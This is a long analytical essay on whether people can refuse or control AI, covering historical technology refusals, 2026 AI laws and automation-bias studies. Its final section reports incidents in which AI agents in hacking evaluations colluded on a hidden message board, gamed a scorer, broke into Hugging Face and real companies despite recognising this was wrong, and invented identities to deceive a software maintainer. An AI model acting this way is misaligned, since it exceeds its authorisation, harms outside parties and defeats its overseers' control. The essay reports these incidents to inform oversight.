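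Refusing nuclear power was more expensive. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, says that American safety oversight has made plants ten times as expensive to build. It puts the loss in some countries at tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. The group's table of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives a lower financial range of $1 billion to $10 billion.

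Most of the deaths that result from refusing nuclear power are caused by coal pollution it would have prevented. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, about three times as many deaths as it expects from the Chernobyl disaster over several decades. So a society can refuse a valuable technology for a long time and still be wrong to do so.

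The refusal of nuclear power also reinforced itself by keeping reactors expensive. The price of a technology tends to fall by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If the fraction is 20 percent, the price falls to about half after three doublings and to about a tenth after ten. According to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition slowed this process for reactors from about 1970. Builders had fewer chances to learn, and the high price discouraged further construction.

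Refusal had less to do with the fate of supersonic flight. The ban closed most routes over land because of sonic boom noise, but Concorde also burned a lot of fuel and carried only about a hundred passengers, so it might have remained a luxury without any ban. Engineers have since worked on quieter aircraft, which helps explain why the American government changed its mind. A refusal based on a specific fault tends to weaken once someone offers to fix that fault.

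Europe has kept most genetically modified crops out of its fields, while the United States, Brazil and Argentina have planted them widely. Europe continued to do this even after the World Trade Organization ruled against its approval delays in 2006. But European farmers feed their animals imported modified soya, much as Italy buys nuclear electricity from France. A country that restricted AI at home could still buy goods that foreign firms made with it. That would reduce the economic loss from restricting AI, but jobs in the industries that make those goods might still move abroad.

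### Why the Luddites lost

The Luddites are the closest precedent for resistance to automation because they were trying to protect their work. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* reports that the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, when as many as a million people worked in textiles.

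Transformer argues that the Luddites were mainly skilled workers defending a privileged position. They had served seven-year apprenticeships, and the law had once protected some of their occupations. Unskilled workers had already known hardship, and everyone who bought clothes gained from cheaper cloth. But the gains took a long time to reach many mill workers, because wages and living standards lagged behind productivity until about the 1840s.

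AI threatens a larger and more influential group, including lawyers, doctors and journalists. Transformer still expects them to lose, because clients will care more about cheaper legal advice than about junior lawyers' careers. This is plausible for any one profession but less convincing if AI threatens most occupations at once, because the people who gain as customers will also lose as workers. Transformer accepts that the scale of opposition will probably depend on how much AI changes.

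### Longer lists, and what critics say about them

Grace argues from her cases that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. She points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was then killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that useful inventions can go undeveloped for years, though nobody had decided to refuse penicillin.

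She also objects to the idea that a delay is worthless if it can't last forever. This is one of her better points, because many of the refusals in the table were temporary or incomplete but still changed what people built for decades.

AI Impacts studied two further cases in detail. One is geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The group estimates it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but scientists and activists have prevented most research. The other is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have sped up COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

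The two cases suggest that restraint can work in different ways. Among climate scientists, it depended on a taboo within a small community. The taboo broke when the editor of a major journal defied it in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Medical regulators' caution is harder to change, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for delaying something good. An AI regulator with the same incentives would probably be cautious, and might be too cautious.

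The biggest reason to doubt these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it isn't clear who would have profited. Faster vaccines would have saved lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling them a month earlier. By contrast, a company that replaces its clerks with software saves their wages. Few cases on Grace's list involve such a direct financial incentive.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has compiled about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says many need much more study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he writes that many people at the time thought the development of such technologies was inevitable. The length of the list is weak evidence of deliberate restraint, because people drop technologies for many reasons. AI Impacts' table includes airships as a possible case of resisted temptation, but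 passengers may have preferred aeroplanes.

A commenter on *Let's think*, a copy of Grace's essay on the AI Alignment Forum, replies that technological progress has been the main cause of humanity's success, so there should be a very strong presumption against stopping almost any technology. Grace's own list gives this some support, since it includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators kept these vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. But the objection is about whether societies should refuse technologies, so it doesn't challenge her evidence that they can.

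*We can prevent progress*, a LessWrong post, has a similar list. A commenter on the post argues that stopping superintelligent AI would be harder than stopping anything on that list. The commenter's reasons are that there was no scientific consensus on the danger at the time and no convincing example of it, that the economic cost would be massive, and that countries would have to coordinate quickly. Agents from OpenAI have since broken into Hugging Face, which is a concrete example of a much smaller danger. The cost and the need for coordination remain, although both are far smaller for a limit on one use of AI than for a ban on building superintelligence.

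### How regulation ended earlier races

Societies usually control technologies by regulating their use rather than refusing them outright. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mines, meatpacking, clothing factories and early aviation. Customers couldn't easily judge the risks, and workers or passengers bore much of the harm, so a careful company had higher costs and gained little in return.

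The two insurers that dropped their human reviewers were in the same position. Governments ended such races by putting unsafe companies at a disadvantage, through inspections, liability for accidents or compulsory labels. The first rules were often too weak. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, but boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 it passed a stricter one that licensed engineers and set up a proper inspection service.

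These are encouraging precedents for the choice view, with two qualifications. The laws usually came after many people had died. New York, for example, tightened its factory safety laws after a 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed 146 people. The laws also made the industries safer but did not determine whether those industries should exist or how many people they should employ.

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI. When they wrote in April 2025, Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety record. Uber's self-driving unit had been notoriously lax about safety, and one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber sold the unit two years later.

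Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, expanded aggressively. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped on top of her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Within weeks California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

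Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped Waymo succeed and that carelessness contributed to the failure of Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. They also criticise Tesla's safety practices. Four companies are too few to show that safety made the difference, particularly since Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and had a wealthy owner. By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers in five American metropolitan areas. Tesla had launched a paid service in Austin that June, with an employee in the car to monitor it. If Tesla overtakes Waymo despite a worse safety record, that will be evidence that the market does not reliably reward safety.

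California's suspension of Cruise's permits is firmer evidence. The state stopped a major company's driverless service in less than a month, while competitors kept operating. But the regulator was deciding how safely the cars had to drive, not whether software should replace taxi drivers at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor's counterexample is social media, where competition made companies less careful and regulators were slow to act. They explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace the harm. Investigators can examine a car that hits someone, but it is hard to tell whether an app caused a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree about the effects of social media in general.

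They add that road safety rules have had more than a century to develop, and that in the early decades of the car, people didn't expect manufacturers to be responsible for safety. Social media may be following the same path. In December 2025, about two decades after social media platforms became popular, Australia began requiring the main ones to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Australia acted without waiting for researchers to agree, but by then companies had to close accounts that children were already using, which fits Collingridge's point that a technology is harder to control once it is widely used.

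Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A hospital can investigate a wrong drug dose, just as a car crash can be investigated. The slow loss of junior jobs, or of the skill to check what software proposes, is more like the harm from social media.

### Laws on AI at the end of 2026

Governments can already restrict AI with laws that don't mention it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and age checks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that most high-risk industries have strict rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI.

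The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its bans on a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in effect from 27 July, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment also bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

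Europe has banned AI uses that few businesses openly defend, but delayed rules that would affect many businesses. The delay may not have been a concession to industry, since Narayanan and Kapoor, who support regulation, thought there were credible concerns that rules for high-risk AI could become too bureaucratic. But companies that spent money preparing for the August 2026 deadline gained no advantage over those that waited, so they may wait next time.

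New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators had approved fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations, but the governor negotiated a limit of $3 million before signing. A $3 million fine may be too small to change the behavior of a company with billions in revenue.

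China's rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the country's largest technology companies would switch off some of their products. China imposed these rules while competing with the United States over AI, which suggests that a government in such a race can still restrain its own companies. The example is limited, though, because companion services probably contribute little to military or industrial strength.

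### Which of the conditions AI meets

Successful refusals usually involved something inspectors could recognise. Nobody can build a nuclear power station unnoticed, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a powerful AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. Uses of AI are often easier to identify. A health ministry can find out whether its hospitals let software read scans alone without knowing how the developer trained it.

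Acting before a technology exists also helps. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because innovation needs money, skilled people and stable laws, while copying needs much less. It is too late to prevent today's language models, which anyone can download, but it could still be possible to prevent more capable systems that only a few companies could build.

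The earlier refusals could also partly succeed. Half as many reactors produce roughly half as much nuclear waste, so each country that refused them reduced the total. AI Impacts worries that one powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, in which case limiting AI as successfully as the world limited nuclear power would not be enough. Partial refusal is much more useful for protecting jobs. A country that reserved teaching for people would keep its teachers in work even if neighbouring countries did not do the same.

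Restricting use may also do less to slow AI than it did to slow nuclear power. Reactor builders had to build reactors to get better at building them, whereas AI companies can improve their models partly in their own laboratories. A ban on AI in courts would keep human judges in their jobs, but the software would probably keep improving, which would strengthen the case for lifting the ban.

Most lasting refusals were based on safety or ethics, and laws that openly protect jobs from machines are much rarer. New Jersey has required attendants to pump petrol since 1949, officially for safety, and thousands of people have jobs as a result. Oregon had a similar law for more than seventy years, but in 2023 it let drivers across the state serve themselves. Such laws can evidently preserve jobs for a long time, as long as customers are willing to keep paying for it.

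## Whether the people who supervise AI systems make the decisions

Compliance with a law that reserves a decision for a person is hard to check. A manager who signs a dismissal may have studied the case for a day or clicked "approve" on whatever the software proposed, and the paperwork looks the same. New Jersey's requirement that attendants pump petrol is easier to check because anyone can see who is holding the pump.

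### Why people approve wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A pharmacist shows it when she accepts a wrong dose that the software suggests, or when she misses a dangerous drug combination because the software raised no alarm.

Some of this reliance is sensible. Suppose an insurance assessor accepts or rejects claims, and she is right 85 percent of the time while her software is right 95 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the software is right in about 77 percent of the cases where they disagree, so she would do better to accept its decision. But if she always does, she catches none of its mistakes. She can improve on the software only if she has evidence about which disagreements to pursue, such as a phone call with the customer that the software has no record of.

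Her working conditions may make that difficult. With 400 claims to approve in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If the software pays claims the moment it approves them, she can only try to get the money back. If her screen shows only the software's summary of a claim, she has no independent information to check it against.

She may also expect more blame for overriding the software than for agreeing with it, because she can point to the software if she accepts bad advice. Suppose a wrong override would bring her three times as much blame as a wrong approval. She would then minimize her expected blame by overriding only when she is more than 75 percent sure that the software is wrong. If both mistakes do equal harm, the right threshold is 50 percent. An employer could correct this by treating the two mistakes alike.

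### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

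Experience clearly helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the scans that came with bad advice. Real software gives bad advice less often than the study did, which could make radiologists less alert to it.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the other group. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points, to roughly 60 percent, so the doctors still resisted much of the bad advice. The study was small, and written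 cases leave out the patient, who might have said something that exposed the error.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. People who had no AI, or a neutral system, chose applicants of different races equally often. When the system strongly favoured one race, participants followed its preference up to 90 percent of the time. They were free to reject every recommendation, and no employer was pressing them to hurry. But they had no stake in the result, and a manager who has to work with the new employee might assess applicants more carefully.

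### A company where output outgrew review

Software companies record who reviewed each change to their code, which makes it possible to track supervision over a longer period. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are code changes the company had accepted.

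*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other changes at the company. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use accounts for a rise of about 46 percent, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

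The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Software took over much of the checking.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, these percentages imply that about nine times as many changes as before went through with no human review. The number that received a written comment also rose by about two thirds, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but on a much smaller share of the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer who silently approves a simple change may have read it and found nothing to add.

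The quality of the code did not obviously suffer. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures would miss an undiscovered security flaw or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which did not limit its engineers' spending on AI.

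When people at the company did review AI-written code, they seem to have taken it seriously. They wrote about 9 percent more comments on it than on other code and took about 20 percent longer from first review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people did 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites research finding that many AI-written pull requests received no review, and that the people involved were often steering the AI agent instead of judging its work independently.

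Human review is one of the weak links that are supposed to keep people in work and in charge. This company dealt with it partly by letting software review and approve code instead. Managers made that decision, so people were still in control at that level. But the managers' target was based on the number of merged pull requests, which measured the extra output but not the drop in how much of it people checked.

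### People who hand over their own judgment

People also defer to AI when no employer is hurrying them. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

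A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or the user said they trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. Anthropic gives approximate rates for each level of severity.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
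| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 percent. Some users had Claude write messages to their partners or relatives, sent them word for word and regretted it.

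Most of these people asked Claude what to do without being tricked into it, and they seldom argued with the answer. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. They also gave potentially distorting conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but users who had apparently acted on false beliefs stayed satisfied. A company therefore can't treat customers' satisfaction as evidence that they are still thinking for themselves.

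These figures measure potential harm, and signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers detected a user adopting a distorted belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and an action that clashed with the user's values in about 1 in 5,600. These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. The model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

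Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in a sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate. The increase could reflect a change in which users gave ratings.

The paper provides little information about supervision at work, even though software development was the most common topic and had one of the lowest rates. The filter removed purely technical conversations, so it would have excluded a case where a programmer accepted a thousand lines of code without reading them.

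### What the law requires of supervisors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the rules for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Providers must also enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

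Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy if doctors trained in AI still follow its bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can build an excellent override button without knowing that a customer will give each supervisor 400 cases in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds per case. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets no limit on their caseload, though a regulator could argue that 72 seconds is too short for a supervisor to oversee the system "effectively".

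The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person independently missed half of the false matches, a quarter would get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller. Although a false match can lead to someone being detained, the rule doesn't apply to police, migration or border authorities where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

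California chose a narrower rule in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, wants AI to "remain a tool controlled by humans", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. From 1 July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss an employee solely on the basis of an automated system's output. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that if employers rely primarily on that output, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the output misleading, the employer may not use the output.

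According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to make "an independent investigation". Under the final law, the reviewer may use either the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and interviews. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software flags an employee as chronically absent, but the reviewer finds in her file that she was on protected leave. The choice of evidence matters because a reviewer who checked only the timecards behind the software's output would have confirmed that she was absent.

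CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which the state labour commissioner or a public prosecutor can seek. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. If a proper check costs $300 in staff time, and an employer who skips it has a one in ten chance of paying the penalty, skipping it costs $50 on average. The law also allows other relief, so the risk may be higher, but the penalty alone is weak, like the insurers' low fine, because breaking the rule can cost less than following it.

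The most useful part of the law may be the information it gives the employee. The employer must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and whom she can contact, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. She knows that she was on leave and has more reason to check than the reviewer does, but she can do so only after she has lost her job.

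### Whether weak oversight is worse than none

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and concluded that people don't appear able to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies can also do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial system by saying that a person will check it, and then the agency and the company that sold the system can avoid responsibility for its mistakes.

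California's law could have this effect, although Green was writing about governments and the law covers employers. The notice to a dismissed employee must say that a human corroborated the software's output. If that person only glanced at the output, the notice makes the dismissal look more careful than it was.

However, employers were using these systems before California required anyone to check them. ITPro cites an OECD survey in which 90 percent of American managers said they had at least one automated management tool. A weak check on a system already in use will probably catch some mistakes. Green's argument is stronger when a government adopts a system only because human oversight is promised. It is difficult to know how often this happens, because nobody can observe what the government would have decided without that promise.

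Green would require agencies to justify each system before they use it, and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could use the system only with approval. People would therefore make the decision while they still had time to think and could say no. The process would be slow, and agencies would need to repeat it because an approved system could get worse as its users or data changed. It would not cover private employers unless legislators extended it to them.

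### Audits and monitoring

Narayanan and Kapoor share some of Green's scepticism. They expect that requiring human approval for every action will either turn approval into a formality or make those who require it lose out to rivals who check less. The software company fits this expectation well, since it avoided the burden of reviewing everything by letting changes through without a human reviewer.

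Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. In "AI as Normal Technology," their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. People don't approve each trade, but they set the size of the fall that triggers a halt and can change it.

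This is real authority over the rule, and it suits markets because a halt does little damage and everyone can see the price. It is not enough for dismissals. A quarterly software audit might reduce the number of wrongful dismissals, but it won't help someone who lost her job in the first week unless she can also appeal to a person with the power to reinstate her.

Audits remove several of the conditions that produce automation bias. Suppose an insurer's software settles 10,000 claims a month and auditors examine 200 of them at random. The auditors can spend an hour on each claim instead of a minute, and they can decide each claim themselves before seeing the software's decision. Because the audits don't delay payments, nobody has much reason to rush the auditors.

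However, a sample can easily miss rare errors. If 2 percent of the settlements are wrong, the chance that the auditors' sample of 200 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent. If only 0.1 percent are wrong, it is about 18 percent. Missing such errors is acceptable when each one costs a customer a few hundred dollars, but not when one could kill a patient.

Monitoring software can look at every case, but then someone has to supervise the monitor. At the software company, AI reviewed most of the code that other AI had written. One program may catch another's mistakes, but it may share them if both learned from similar data. An audit that finds serious problems helps little if the organisation no longer has people who could take over from the software, as with the health service that stopped training radiologists.

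Narayanan and Kapoor's alternatives can let people decide what a system may do, how many errors are acceptable and when to stop it, but they leave most individual decisions to the software. Many people would accept that for drug orders and insurance claims, provided that the system stays within its limits and the managers who set those limits would notice if it didn't. They might not accept it for prison sentences, because a defendant can reasonably want a person to consider her case even if software makes fewer mistakes on average.

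### How to measure a supervisor's authority

The simplest statistic, how often supervisors override the system, is nearly useless alone because it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. If software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, two supervisors could each override it 50 times, with one correcting every mistake and the other reversing only correct decisions.

| | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers overturned |
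|---|---|---|
| **Careful supervisor** | 40 of 50 | 10 of 950 |
| **Supervisor who overrides at random** | 2 or 3 of 50 | 47 or 48 of 950 |

Two supervisors can have the same override rate of 5 percent even though one prevents most of the harm and the other adds to it. An organisation therefore needs to know how often its supervisors override the system when it is wrong, and how often they override it when it is right. Kottler's radiologist, who accepted almost every answer, corrected at most one mistake in five.

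Calculating this requires knowing which answers were wrong. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security screeners see, and record how many the screeners spot. A hospital or an employer could do the same with false recommendations, as long as it intercepted them before they harmed anyone. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the results would overstate how many real errors supervisors catch.

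A second test would have supervisors decide a random sample of cases before they see the software's answer. If they often disagree with the software in this sample but almost never override it in normal work, they are deferring to it. If they were right in many of those disagreements, deferring is causing errors. The organisation could then give them more time or information and see whether the gap between how often they disagree and how often they override narrows.

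Supervisors' skill isn't enough if nobody respects their decisions. Employers could record how often managers reverse supervisors' overrides, and whether supervisors who override the system more than their colleagues get worse appraisals. They could also report how long it takes to correct or switch off a system after supervisors start reporting the same fault. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much work people review, and how thoroughly, alongside output targets. A regulator could ask for the same figures before accepting an employer's claim that a human made the decision.

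## Whether AI systems stay within the limits people set

Audits, spending caps, appeals and the choice view all assume that an AI system does roughly the job someone gave it. If a hospital lets an agent order drugs, the hospital's decision settles what happens only as long as the agent orders drugs and does nothing else.

Many AI safety researchers doubt that more capable agents will be so predictable. Developers train agents to reach goals, and a more capable agent can find more ways to reach them, including some that nobody would have approved. The person who deploys the agent chooses the goal, but not everything the agent does to reach it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, calls their idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong".

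In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that agents had gone beyond a test and acted against real companies or people. All three were measuring how well the agents could hack. The incidents happened before anyone had decided to deploy these agents, and the choice view relies on that decision.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

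OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into software and retrieve hidden text as proof. The company ran the agents without many of the safeguards its customers' models have. It had authorised them to attack the practice software, but not to use the internet, communicate with one another or access anyone else's computers.

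Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

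ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to get a passing score by cheating, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking in. But they expected an automated scorer to reject text obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the text was obtained, so the agents could have submitted it on the first day and passed.

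Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

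OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security staff who repaired it wiped the message board without understanding what it was for. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents soon had a new board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a June alert did not stop the testing either.

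The main attack began on 11 July. Early the next day, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company learned that it was behind the Hugging Face attack when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been.

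### The tests at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the findings. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate case that the institute caught while its tests were running.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
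| **What people had allowed** | Attacks on practice software, without internet access | Attacks on simulated companies. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a mistake had left it open | Attacks on a simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools |
| **Scale** | About 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face | 6 of 141,006 test runs, affecting three organisations | 19 actions in 10 of 122 test runs |
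| **Time to discovery** | 8 days from the main attack, and nearly 8 weeks from the first sighting | About three months for the earliest case | Three days |
| **Discovery to disclosure** | 2 days | 6 days | Less than a month |
| **Known harm** | Agents took credentials and some private data | Agents took credentials, reached several hundred database records and ran malicious code on 15 systems | None found |
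| **What stopped it** | Hugging Face shut the agents out | One model stopped by itself, and a software registry removed a malicious package | A volunteer's caution and AISI's staff, who ended every run within an hour of an alert |

Anthropic's agents acted more excusably than OpenAI's, since they had been instructed to break into a fictional company and told that everything around them was a simulation. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

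The excuse covers some of what the three models did. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and each time it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then dismissed the concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. A newer research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one.

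At AISI, one agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had not thought to forbid deception either.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its task in one of its 35 runs. The difference suggests that the model matters as well as the setting, but the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

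### Alignment, security or a normal accident

Security specialists have mostly blamed the companies. None of the three organisations was using live monitoring that could have stopped the agents as they acted. OpenAI admits that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face if it had been running on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI later gave a model the same kind of test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, and found that attempts to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

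But OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Poor security also doesn't explain why hundreds of agents tried to get out.

Safety researchers explain that part as a failure of alignment, and OpenAI's own findings support them. During the research model's training, some agents earned rewards by cheating in elaborate ways, such as searching for hidden test files, and they did this more as training went on. Agents also rarely gave up. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised teamwork came from training in which agents learned to cooperate on shared tasks.

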